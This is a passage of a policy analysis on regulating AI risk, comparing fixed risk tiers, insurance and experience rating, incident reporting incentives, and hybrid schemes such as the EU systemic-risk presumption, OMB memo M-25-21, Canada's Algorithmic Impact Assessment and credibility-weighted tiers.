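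Insurers can't yet set these prices from loss records. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, so last year's claims may involve quite different products. They recommend using test results in place of claims data, which means any weakness in the tests also affects the insurer's price.

Most insurers haven't priced AI risk yet. As of March 2026, over 90% of their exposure to AI agents was in policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, which the industry calls silent coverage. Insurers have started to exclude AI explicitly. Standard wording that took effect in January 2026 lets US insurers remove generative AI from general liability policies, and regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers filed. Policies written specifically for AI exist, but they pay at most $50 million.

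Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found a public position in 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Of these, 53% claimed cover, 28% were silent and 20% were exclusions. Hallucination was among the threats that products most often claimed to cover. No product claimed to cover employees who use AI tools without permission. One exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley ruled out 39 of the 55 threats.

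The 53% figure is based on what companies advertise, not what their contracts would pay, so it doesn't mean that insurers cover half of AI risk. Cover was also bound to appear often because 14 of the 26 items were AI-specific products. The 53% and 90% figures are compatible because the new products are numerous but small, while most of the exposure is in older policies.

Insurers also have to consider the risk that many AI products fail at once. Three companies supply the models for over 80% of business use, so a fault in one model could cause losses in thousands of products on the same day. Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that covers such losses across many insurers' customers. Trout and colleagues suggest excluding failures of the underlying model from coverage, although an insurer would need good technical logs to prove what caused a loss. Assessing each AI product separately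 can't reveal this shared risk, so a regulator could find every product acceptable and still miss it.

### What categories do better

The economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed the choice between fixed categories and case-by-case judgment in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, while a judge decides what a standard requires afterwards, as with a ban on driving at an excessive speed. Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more each time someone has to follow or apply them, so rules are usually cheaper when the same question comes up often.

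Suppose writing a set of tiers costs €5 million and applying it costs €2,000 per product, while case-by-case assessment costs €500,000 to set up and €50,000 per product. Tiers are cheaper once there are more than about 94 products. Assessment can still be worth its higher cost if it sorts products better. In the earlier example of 100 systems, a perfect assessment avoided €19.4 million of needless duties, so it would be worth up to €194,000 per system. The FDA's De Novo fee alone is close to that amount, though the 510(k) fee is far below it. The FDA pools its fees, so they don't show what any one review costs, and they exclude what manufacturers spend producing the evidence.

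Categories also give companies notice before they invest. A vendor knows from the start that it is building hiring software, and a developer can calculate in advance how much computation training will use. With individual assessment, the vendor learns the result only after it has paid to build the product. Kaplow argued that people are more likely to do what the law wants if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

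Another advantage of categories is that two companies with the same kind of product get the same duties, regardless of which official handles the file or how much each company can spend on evidence. The FDA reduces the effect of differences in budget by charging small businesses a quarter of the standard fee for these three routes. But equal treatment is a weaker argument for categories when the products differ as much as Tool A and Tool B.

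Category-based rules are also easier to enforce, because an official can often tell what a product is for by reading its advertising. To verify that restricted access keeps a model away from criminals, Anterola and colleagues would want data on failed identity checks, stolen accounts and ways around the monitoring. They point out that no authority currently has the power to demand such data for a threshold shared by all companies.

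Kaplow also noted that a rule doesn't have to be simple. Lawmakers could require hiring software to reject fewer than one qualified applicant in 100 in a specified test. Vendors would know the pass mark in advance and could run the test during development. The rule would also separate Tool A from Tool B. Such a rule works for errors common enough to count, but nobody could run enough tests to set a similar pass mark for catastrophes.

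## How developers respond to tiers and to individual ratings

A threshold gives a vendor a reason to bring a system's expected harm just below it, but no reason to reduce the harm further. Suppose lawmakers could measure each system's expected harm and set the threshold at 100 units a year. Each system at or above the threshold has duties that cost its vendor €200,000 a year, and systems below it have no duties. The table compares this tier with a charge of €2,000 a year for each unit of expected harm.

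| Change in yearly harm | Harm avoided | Vendor's saving under the tier | Vendor's saving under the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 to 110 | 190 | €0 | €380,000 |
| 110 to 99 | 11 | €200,000 | €22,000 |
| 99 to 20 | 79 | €0 | €158,000 |

Under the tier, only the smallest improvement saves the vendor any money. Real incentives are less extreme, because vendors also worry about customers and lawsuits. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems also increase somewhat with a system's concrete risks, but for minimal-risk systems, as Gasiola and colleagues note, the Act only encourages voluntary codes of conduct.

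The Act's incentives are worse than the example's in one respect, because the Act assigns the high-risk tier mainly by use. A hiring vendor that halves its wrongful rejections stays in that tier, but it can leave by changing what the product does or what its documents say it is for. Changing the product can be a real improvement, as when a vendor removes a ranking feature to qualify for the exception for minor tasks, but changing only the documents does nothing for applicants.

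### Evidence from AI companies

So far there is more argument than evidence about whether AI companies behave this way. The duties for listed uses don't start until December 2027, so vendors have had little to gain yet from redefining a product or claiming an exception.

*Bounding the Black Box* cites two legal scholars, Ebers and Wachter. Ebers argues that providers largely certify themselves, without independent technical scrutiny. Wachter argues that industry lobbying produced the broad exceptions in Article 6(3). If Wachter is right, companies have already responded to the tiers by lobbying to narrow the high-risk category instead of changing their products.

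Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that identifies four ways to build a model with frontier capabilities while staying under a compute threshold. Three involve building on or enlarging existing models, and the fourth uses more computation when the model runs. This work shows that developers could avoid the threshold, but not that any have done so. All four methods also save money on training, so developers have commercial reasons to use them anyway.

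One could test for avoidance by counting models on each side of a threshold. If developers were limiting training compute to avoid the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, models should cluster just below it and be scarce just above it. Epoch AI's 2025 list can't settle this because it omits models clearly below the threshold. It places 12 models just above the threshold, which doesn't look like a gap, but developers trained many of them before the EU's duties applied.

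A company that keeps an AI product out of Europe may be responding to data protection or competition law as well as the AI Act, so we can't infer a tier's effect from its decision.

Companies outside AI may adjust to legal cutoffs. When US states reformed health insurance for small employers, the new rules applied only to firms below a certain size. Kapur, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2006), in *Do Small Group Health Insurance Regulations Influence Small Business Growth?*, found some evidence that firms near the cutoff changed their size. Changing whether to hire a worker costs more than rewriting a product description, so AI vendors might respond to risk tiers at least as much.

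### Paying for one's own losses

Experience rating works more like the charge in the table. In California, an employer's premium for workers' compensation, which covers injuries at work, depends on its experience modification, or X-Mod. The X-Mod compares the employer's claims over three years with those expected for employers of similar size in the same industry, so preventing another injury is always worth something to the employer. An employer with a standard premium of $50,000 pays roughly $60,000 if its X-Mod is 120% and $45,000 if it is 90%.

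The reward can be small, though. Under the credibility formula, an employer that permanently cuts its losses by $10,000 a year eventually saves Z times that amount, or $1,000 a year if Z is 0.1. Experience rating would therefore provide little incentive to prevent AI harms that are too rare to give a system's record much weight.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested the incentive in *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (2023), using records from 2008 to 2019. They work for the bureau that administers California's rating system. Their difference-in-differences design compares the change in one group with the change in a similar group, so that trends affecting both cancel out.

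They first compared 5,309 employers that had just become large enough for an X-Mod with 2,644 that remained just below the cutoff. In the first year, claims among newly rated employers were 17% lower than the comparison group's trend would predict. The result wasn't statistically significant, and the published standard error is consistent with anything from about 41% fewer claims to 17% more. The gap was also almost entirely due to a rise in claims in the comparison group, since claims among newly rated employers stayed flat.

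The second comparison is more convincing. It was between 14,757 employers whose X-Mod rose from below 100% to above it, by an average of 34 percentage points, and 226,177 other rated employers. Claims in the first group fell 3% relative to the second in the first year and 8% by the third, and the difference was statistically significant in all three years. Claims involving lost wages, which tend to be more serious, fell 11% by the third year.

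A bad year often precedes a better one by chance, and the improvement would look like a response to the higher premium. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out the years that determined the X-Mod and measuring the change from the following year. But some of the decline could have happened without the higher premium. If an employer had hired many inexperienced workers, for example, its injuries might have fallen gradually as they learned the job.

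Construction employers had the largest response, a 15% relative fall by the third year. They face fixed cutoffs as well as premiums that change gradually with their X-Mod. Some construction projects accept bids only from companies with an X-Mod below a set level, and an X-Mod of 125% or more can trigger a state inspection.

Other studies are broadly favourable to experience rating, but not unanimous. A RAND study found that losses fell by 6% to 9% among businesses that became experience-rated, according to WorkCompCentral. A 2022 review, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, cites an earlier review that found moderate evidence that experience rating reduces injuries. The 2022 review itself found no clear evidence of this, but it didn't include all the same studies.

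The design of the rating also affects how organisations respond. Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating design differences lead to different outcomes in Ontario and B.C* (2016) describes a study that followed 13,000 organisations in Ontario and 6,600 in British Columbia for five years. Ontario issued rebates and surcharges, which could be large, at the end of each year. British Columbia adjusted premiums gradually, based on a longer record. Both schemes reduced claims. The effect was larger and faster in Ontario but lasted longer in British Columbia.

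### Fewer injuries or fewer reports

All these studies count claims, and an employer can reduce its claims without preventing injuries. It might pressure a worker not to file a claim, or bring an injured worker in to sit at a desk so that the injury doesn't count as lost time.

Zhang and colleagues barely tested for this. They point out that serious claims are harder to suppress and fell at least as much as claims overall. Relabelling alone can't explain their result either, because moving a claim between categories doesn't change the total.

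Ontario's data look more suspicious, because real safety improvements wouldn't normally produce the pattern they show. In 2012 research described by the Institute for Work & Health, firms facing larger premium adjustments had fewer lost-time claims but more claims without lost time. They also had more permanent injuries recorded as involving no time off, more denied claims, and more claims that reopened after the firm was no longer financially responsible.

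Another Ontario study, *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation*, used records from 21,558 firms between 1998 and 2007. The province greatly increased the degree of experience rating in 2004. Several kinds of claims fell afterwards, but in line with long-term trends. The uneven pattern again suggested that firms were partly managing claims.

The Institute for Work & Health's *Nature and extent of claim suppression in B.C.’s workers’ compensation system* (2021) reports a survey of 699 people who said they had been injured or made ill by their work. Between 3.7% and 13% had experienced claim suppression, depending on the definition, and the lower figures are more likely. The survey had no comparison group without experience rating, so it doesn't show how much of the suppression was due to experience rating.

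Of the workers who lost at least two days of work, 54% didn't claim. About 40% of those didn't know that they could claim or how to do it, and 36% thought it wasn't worth the trouble or had other pay. Only 14% mentioned pressure, including from colleagues, so suppression wasn't the main reason for missing claims. AI incident records would probably have even larger gaps, since rejected applicants may not know that software was involved.

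### When a report can raise the tier

US factory inspections are a closer parallel to AI tiers. In late 1981, safety officers from the federal government and several states began checking plants' injury records on site, and a plant with a low recorded injury rate could avoid a full inspection. Ruser and Smith (1988), in *The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries*, used data on 3,059 uninspected plants to compare changes in reported injury rates in states and industries that used the new procedure with changes in those that didn't. Reported rates fell by 5% to 14% at plants potentially subject to the procedure.

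Some of those plants may have improved safety to avoid inspection. But the fall is about the same size as the improvements attributed to experience rating. If a regulator announced that incident reports could move an AI system into a stricter tier and reports then fell by 10%, the regulator couldn't tell from the reports alone whether systems had become safer.

Uneven reporting would also penalise honesty. If two hiring tools each cause 100 incidents, but one vendor reports 80 and the other reports 20, a regulator relying on these reports would put the more honest vendor in the stricter tier.

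California's current law avoids the most direct form of this problem because its tiers for frontier developers depend on computation and revenue, so an incident report can't change a model's tier. A developer may still fear bad publicity or a lawsuit.

### Getting firms to report

An obvious remedy is to punish concealment. For a company that considers only money, the expected penalty has to exceed what it saves by staying silent:

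Penalty × chance of discovery > cost of reporting

If reporting would bring a developer new duties that cost €200,000, and the chance of discovery is 5%, the penalty for not reporting has to exceed €4 million to make reporting the less expensive choice. If the maximum penalty is $1 million, as in California's law, and reporting would cost $200,000, the chance of discovery has to exceed 20%.

Workplace regulators have rarely come close to that. According to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, in 2019 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) identified nearly 220,000 employers that might not have submitted required injury data. OSHA mailed reminder postcards to about 27,000 of them. Between December 2017 and September 2019, it cited 255 employers for failing to report.

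Submitted records can also be wrong. Reliable Plant's *Enhancing OSHA audit process could improve data accuracy* reports that OSHA audited the records of about 250 worksites a year out of roughly 130,000 in high-hazard industries, or one in 520. If these audits were the only way to discover concealment, a penalty would have to be more than 520 times the employer's gain to deter it. Inspectors also didn't always interview workers, who were the only source of information besides the employer.

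Independent data are therefore valuable. CLEAR (2014), a US Department of Labor research clearinghouse, reviewed studies of whether inspections reduce injuries. Most relied on surveys in which firms reported their own injuries, but the study CLEAR considered strongest used workers' compensation records. It found that inspections reduced injury rates by 9% and injury costs by 26%. Compensation records have gaps too, but they don't come solely from the inspected firm. For AI, a regulator could compare vendors' reports with customers' logs, complaints from affected people and insurance claims.

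Protecting the people who report can also help. In *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024) found that the spread of state rules against firing workers for whistleblowing or filing compensation claims explained 14% of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. Deaths are hard to hide, so a fall in fatal injury rates is better evidence of improved safety than a fall in claims.

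A regulator can also discourage hiding incidents by limiting how much a report affects the rating. California leaves the first $250 of every claim out of the X-Mod, which according to WCIRB's *The first $250 of every claim is excluded* removes any incentive that experience rating creates to hide small claims. An AI regulator could require reports of minor incidents but leave them out of the rating, or count an incident less if the vendor reports it before anyone else finds it.

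Rewarding vendors for having no incidents would be a mistake. In the British Columbia survey, 41% of employers that workers described as suppressing claims ran bonus schemes for accident-free workplaces, compared with 6% of the others. These schemes may not have caused the suppression, but they gave colleagues a reason to help suppress claims.

### Insurers as regulators

Insurers might provide better incentives than either tiers or incident reports, since they lose money when their customers cause harm. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because a company may take less care when someone else will pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Trout works for a company that insures AI products, but the company didn't fund the research.

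The answer depends first on how poor the developer's incentives were before insurance. A developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause $50 billion in damage has no financial reason to worry about the last $45 billion. Mandatory insurance would make it pay for some of that risk every year through its premium. Competitive pressure and overconfident founders can also lead to too little care. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than the developer's customers. Customers can at least avoid a product they know is dangerous.

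The insurer must then have a reason and the means to reduce harm. Several conditions make this more likely:

- Policies are large. Insurance insiders told Trout that those above about $100 million get disproportionate attention.
- The insurer specialises in the industry. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums to the results.
- The customers own the insurer, an arrangement called a mutual, so they benefit directly from lower losses.
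- One insurer covers the whole market, so rivals can't take advantage of its safety research for free.
- The law assigns liability clearly and strictly, which makes preventing harm more profitable than disputing blame.

The last condition addresses concealment. A liability insurer saves money whenever its customer avoids paying, even if the harm still happens. Trout cites research showing that cyber insurers helped firms hire lawyers who hid damaging information.

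Evidence from pollution insurance fits the distinction between small and catastrophic risks. Insurance for frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to have increased harm, while insurance for disasters such as leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced it.

Trout thinks a broad insurance requirement for AI would achieve little. With limits of around $100 million, insurers would spread their efforts over many customers and exclude catastrophes if they could. The largest companies would use captives, which are insurers they own.

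The proposed alternative is a narrow mandate that would require only the few frontier developers to carry insurance, and only for named catastrophic risks. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover, which is at least 40 times the largest payout available under AI-specific policies in early 2026. Insurers couldn't exclude biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, and developers couldn't use captive insurers, which they own themselves, to meet the requirement.

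Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't offer this cover, since Trout expects the market to fail at limits much above $500 million. Lawmakers would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If developers didn't form one, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

One of the three objections Trout answers is that nobody can price the risk of a particular frontier developer. Trout largely accepts this, but says insurers could still base premiums on a company's size and sector, which would discourage the company from deploying AI too widely. Insurers could also refuse to cover companies that lack certain safeguards.

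Basing insurance premiums only on size and sector gives up much of what makes insurance attractive. Such a premium is another class average, so a developer wouldn't pay less for being more careful than its rivals. The incentive for care would have to come from the required safeguards, but a developer gains nothing by exceeding them, just as it gains nothing by exceeding the requirements of a tier.

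Trout also points to cyber insurers, which paid only about 32% of their premiums in claims in 2017 despite two major attacks. This shows that they priced the market as a whole well, but not that they priced individual customers well. Trout acknowledges that extensive exclusions for catastrophes also helped, and the proposed mandate would forbid many such exclusions.

A second objection is that insurers would lobby to limit developers' liability. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people would oppose the insurers, that courts often award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of US liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found little sign of insurers' influence.

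The third concern is that private regulation could discourage governments from developing their own expertise. Trout takes this seriously but notes that private and government regulation can support each other, as when car insurers lobbied for mandatory airbags. Governments would need that expertise anyway for harms that liability insurance handles badly, such as those whose cause nobody can prove.

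## Hybrid schemes that start from a tier and adjust it

A regulator can also use a hybrid scheme, which starts from a tier and adjusts the result with evidence about the individual system. The EU, the US government and Canada already have such schemes, but unlike an insurer, none of them gives a set weight to a system's measured error rate.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

A developer whose model is above the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. With the notification, the developer can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the developer. If its arguments aren't well enough substantiated,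 the Commission must reject them and the model stays in the tier.

The timing makes this hard. A developer usually knows before training that its model will cross the threshold, so the two weeks can run out before training ends. The model would then have no users, incidents or final test results, so Z, the credibility weight given to its own record, would be close to zero. The developer would have to argue from the design and from forecasts.

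The Commission can also move a model up by designating it as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. The criteria, in Annex XIII of the Act, include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. Six months after a designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new and detailed reasons, and it can ask again six months after each refusal. Article 52 does not provide this review for models that entered the tier by crossing the compute threshold, although those models build up a record just as quickly.

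The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have published one or announced any designation or exemption. So nobody outside the Commission can tell how strong a developer's argument for an exemption has to be. The lack of exemptions is weak evidence that the threshold sorts models well, since a developer that expected to lose had little reason to ask for one.

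*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission gained power in August to evaluate models, which lets it collect its own evidence. But the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists incident reporting among the extra duties for models with systemic risk, and the duty doesn't cover models outside that tier. The Commission therefore gets the least information about the models it might need to designate.

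### High-impact uses in US agencies

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) applies a similar presumption to US agencies' own use of AI. OMB's *Memo M-25-21* (2025) defines a use as high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects matters such as people's rights, safety or access to housing. The memo lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, crime forecasting and the screening of applicants for federal jobs. Agencies have to test high-impact uses before deployment, assess their effects, monitor them and, where appropriate, let people appeal.

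An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can reverse the decision at any time. The chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard for a particular system, for example if the safeguard would make people less safe overall. A waiver requires a risk assessment of that system in its setting, so it is a form of individual assessment. The written exception is closer to a finer classification by use, because it depends on the role the output plays in a decision, not on how often the output is wrong.

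Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventories. They labelled 445 of these high-impact and another 110 as presumed high-impact but not actually so. Agencies made an exception for about one in five listed uses if all 445 came from the 15 listed categories, and for a larger share if some of them did not.

The table uses counts from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which tabulates OMB's data.

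| Agency | Reported uses | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

NASA says most of its AI is still in research. The contrast between the two health departments is harder to explain. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 166 health and medical uses at Veterans Affairs and 89 at Health and Human Services. The departments do different work, but the gap between 215 and two suggests they also interpret the definition differently.

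The phrase "principal basis" probably causes much of the trouble. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, calls the definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many agencies cited it when they made exceptions. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, points out that AI often informs a person who then decides. It is then hard to tell whether the AI's output is the principal basis for the decision, though easy to tell whether it is part of the process.

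When agencies have changed a use's risk label, they have usually lowered it. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept the label and 32 lost it, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Eight other uses gained the label. The government changed the definition between the two inventories, and agencies justified more than half of the downgrades with the "principal basis" test, so the downgrades don't show that the systems became safer. FedScoop also reports that some agencies removed high-impact labels around April 2026, when they had to stop any high-impact use that lacked the required safeguards. Some of those labels may have been mistakes, but the timing is also consistent with agencies avoiding the safeguards.

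The inventories don't yet contain enough evidence to adjust a system's tier based on its performance. For 318 of the 445 high-impact uses, agencies didn't state whether they had tested the system before deployment. An agency that left the field blank may still have run tests, and some of these systems weren't yet in use. But Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact uses and found that over 85% lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

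M-25-21 deals with drift better than the EU's law. Its definition of a "significant modification" includes a major change in the context or scope of use, even if the software stays the same. Under such a definition, the retailer in the earlier example would have to reassess its delivery chatbot once customers started asking it about medicines.

### A Canadian score, step by step

Before a Canadian federal department automates a decision, it fills in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risks and 41 about safeguards. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the risk answers produce a raw score of up to 169 and the safeguard answers a mitigation score of up to 77. If a project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, its raw score is reduced by 15%. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum,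 puts the project in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. Higher levels have stricter requirements, including for peer review and human involvement.

PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* scored a prototype assistant that helps staff clear a backlog of federal pay cases. PSPC is Canada's public services and procurement department. The assessment used an older version of the questionnaire, and its result matches the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's earlier scale, which had a maximum raw score of 126 and a maximum mitigation score of 46. The calculation has four steps:

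1. The risk answers add up to 54. For example, the project gets 3 points because the people affected are particularly vulnerable, and 4 because the system uses personal information.
2. The safeguard answers add up to 37. That is 80.4% of 46, just enough for the deduction.
3. The final score is 54 × 0.85 = 45.9, which rounds to 46.
4. As a share of 126, this is about 37%, so the project is in Level II.

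Without the deduction, the project would have scored 43% and still been in Level II, so the deduction didn't change its duties.

An assessment by Canada's immigration department, IRCC (2023), shows how sharp the 80% cutoff is. The project it assessed had a raw score of 52 and a mitigation score of 35, which is 76% of the same maximum, so it got no deduction and its final score stayed at 52. The pay assistant had a higher raw score but ended up six points lower because it had two more mitigation points.

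The deduction affects a project's duties only if the raw score is a little above a boundary. On the current scale, a raw score of 90 is 53% of the maximum, which is Level III. The deduction would reduce it to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. A department needs at least 62 mitigation points to get the deduction, so one more safeguard doesn't improve the score of a department that is well short of 62 or already past it. Thresholds have the same weakness for AI vendors.

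The instructions also have an odd rule that a department should choose the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but it gives unknown risks the lowest possible score. An insurer with no information about a customer would instead use the class average.

The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes that the tool relies on self-assessment. Departments must publish the results and update the assessment on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. But the score depends on answers about the system's design, data and likely effects, so two systems with the same answers get the same score even if one makes ten times as many errors.

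### A tier weighted by credibility

An insurer would adjust the tier using the system's own record of errors. Suppose systems in a high tier make an average of 5 harmful errors per 10,000 decisions, and the duties are meant for systems above 3. K, the number of decisions at which a system's own record counts as much as the class average, is 20,000. Auditors find that one system in the tier makes only 1 harmful error per 10,000 decisions. After 5,000 audited decisions:

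Z = 5,000 / (5,000 + 20,000) = 0.2

Estimate = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.2

The system therefore stays in the high tier. After 60,000 decisions, Z is 0.75 and the estimate is 2.0, so it leaves.

The same formula can move a system up. Suppose a lower tier averages 1 error per 10,000 decisions and has the same K, but one of its systems makes 9. That system's estimate reaches 3 per 10,000 after about 6,700 decisions.

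| Audited decisions | Z | Safe system in the high tier | Poor system in the low tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.20 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 6,667 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 20,000 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 60,000 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 7.0 |

Real records contain whole numbers of errors. A system with 1 error per 10,000 decisions would average half an error in 5,000, so auditors would usually find none or one. The estimate would be 4.0 or 4.4, and the system would stay in the high tier either way.

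The formula is slow to catch the poor system. By the time the estimate reaches 3, the system has made about six harmful errors, while a typical member of its class would have made fewer than one. This is because a K of 20,000 implies that true error rates in the low tier have a standard deviation of only about 0.7 per 10,000, which puts a rate of 9 more than ten standard deviations above the average. A regulator that thinks such systems exist should use a smaller K in the low tier, or investigate any cluster of errors without waiting for the estimate to cross the threshold.

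### What the formula lacks

The formula treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad. A safe system's estimate reaches 3 after 20,000 decisions with two errors. If the true rates in the class follow a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that actuaries often use for accident rates, there is a 46% chance that the system's true rate is above 3.

In the earlier example of 100 systems, duties were worth imposing on a system if it had more than a 2% chance of being dangerous. Suppose the regulator applies that standard here and counts any true rate above 3 as dangerous. With six errors in 60,000 decisions, the system still has a 3.4% chance of being dangerous, so it would have to stay in the high tier even though its estimated rate is only 2.0. With seven errors in 70,000 decisions, the chance falls to 1.6% and the system could leave.

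Under the same standard, a single error in its first 5,000 decisions would move a low-tier system into the high tier. The poor system would typically make its first error after about 1,100 decisions, so the regulator would catch it much sooner than after 6,700. But 39% of systems with the low tier's average error rate would also move up. Most of these false alarms would be short, because a system with no further errors would drop back below 2% soon after its 5,000th decision.

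Updates are another problem, since a new version may not behave like the one the record describes. If the regulator discards the record after each major update, the safe system's estimate returns to 5.0. The poor system's estimate returns to 1.0, so its vendor can escape a bad record by releasing a major update.

Discounting old records is probably better than deleting them. If each decision made before the update counts as a quarter of a decision, 60,000 decisions count as 15,000. The safe system's estimate rises to 3.3, so it returns to the high tier until it has made about 5,000 more decisions at the same error rate. The poor system's estimate is 4.4, so it stays in the high tier. The choice of a quarter is arbitrary, and a regulator would need data on how much updates change error rates to choose a better fraction.

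A clean record of ordinary decisions shows little about the risk of catastrophe. By the 3/n bound, 60,000 decisions without a disaster are consistent with a rate as high as one disaster in 20,000. A regulator could score common errors by blending a system's record with the class average, then add a fixed amount for catastrophic harm that the record can't reduce. If that amount alone is above the cut-off, no system can leave the tier, however clean its record. Alternatively, the regulator could exempt vendors with good records from duties aimed at common errors, such as frequent audits, but keep those aimed at disasters, such as an emergency stop.

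### Other proposals

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers that determine who may use a model and under what conditions. Each model is assigned the highest tier that any of four measures indicates: its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in the field where it is used, and its declared use and safety record. A developer can't lower the tier by calling a powerful model educational. A regulator can place a model one tier higher until its developer supplies evidence that it is safe. A system's tier would therefore depend less on its vendor's description than it does under the EU's use-based tiers.

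Taking the highest of several measures means that fewer systems escape duties they should have, but more receive duties they don't need. Suppose each of the four measures misses a dangerous system 30% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. All four would miss the same dangerous system less than 1% of the time, but at least one would wrongly flag a safe system 34% of the time. Real measures would share some of their errors, so both effects would be weaker. None of the five contributions Toh and Jain list for their paper is a trial on real systems.

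Tiers could also change at fixed points in a system's life. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends classifying a system several times, from before its initial training until after its release. It recommends estimating the probability and severity of harm where the data allow, as in cybersecurity, and using scenarios for risks that are hard to quantify, such as loss of control. An early classification might have helped with the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. The recommendations came from a meeting of experts, who didn't test them by classifying real systems.

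Another possible criterion is a model's reach, which Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025) define in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* as the number of people who interact with it directly. Developers would report their user numbers once those numbers passed a threshold, and passing a second, higher threshold would trigger a closer look. The aim is to catch models that do harm through wide use, for example by spreading a bias, even if they aren't among the most capable.

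Counting direct users would cover part of what compute thresholds miss, but in some cases it counts the wrong people. If 50 recruiters use a hiring tool to screen two million applications, the count is 50 and excludes the applicants the tool wrongly rejects.

The EU already uses reach in its law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, reported that ChatGPT came under that law's stricter rules on 31 August 2026. This was because it had more than 45 million users in the EU, according to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *EU designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox for enhanced Digital Services Act scrutiny*. Reach is the only one of these proposed criteria that a regulator has clearly applied to a major AI product, though under a different law. The designation shows that regulators can count users, but it doesn't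 show that user counts identify the most harmful systems.

The most ambitious proposal would update a system's rating continuously. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe a Bayesian model that divides a system's expected harm among its data, hardware and algorithms. It starts with a prior estimate for each, which plays the same role as a class average. The model then repeats four steps:

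1. Predict how the system will interact with its surroundings.
2. Measure how far the actual interaction differs from the prediction.
3. Infer which component could explain the difference.
4. Update the estimates.

If the estimated risk is too high, the operator can restrict or replace a component.

CENTRY has one clear advantage over the credibility formula: it allows risk to change over time. But it responds to unexpected behaviour, which isn't the same as harm. A hiring tool that has always rejected applicants with foreign degrees behaves predictably, so it might never trigger a large update. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that someone still has to define harm and set acceptable limits for each field. Their basic version also has no separate component for human oversight or the setting in which people use the system. The match threshold in the British police searches shows why this matters.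 The paper supports CENTRY with mathematical proofs and an illustrative example but doesn't test it on a deployed system.

### Objections to hybrid schemes

Many systems will never have enough data. A specialised product that makes 2,000 decisions a year would need ten years to reach a Z of 0.5 in the example above, and by then it would probably be a different product. This is a weak reason to reject the formula, because a system with little data stays near its tier's average, as it would without a hybrid scheme. Laboratory tests can also add observations if they resemble real use.

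K is harder to estimate because, without comparable records from many systems, the first value would be a guess. It is safer to guess high.

Another objection is that hybrids are too complicated. The arithmetic is simple, but auditing takes substantial work because the regulator can't rely on vendors' own error counts. If checking a decision costs €3, auditing 20,000 decisions costs €60,000, which is worthwhile for a vendor that would save €200,000 a year in duties but not for one that would save €10,000.

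The regulator could therefore make audits voluntary for vendors that want to leave the high tier, and have those vendors pay for them. Voluntary audits wouldn't work in the low tier, because a vendor with a poor system would never volunteer. The regulator would have to choose which low-tier systems to audit, either at random or after complaints.

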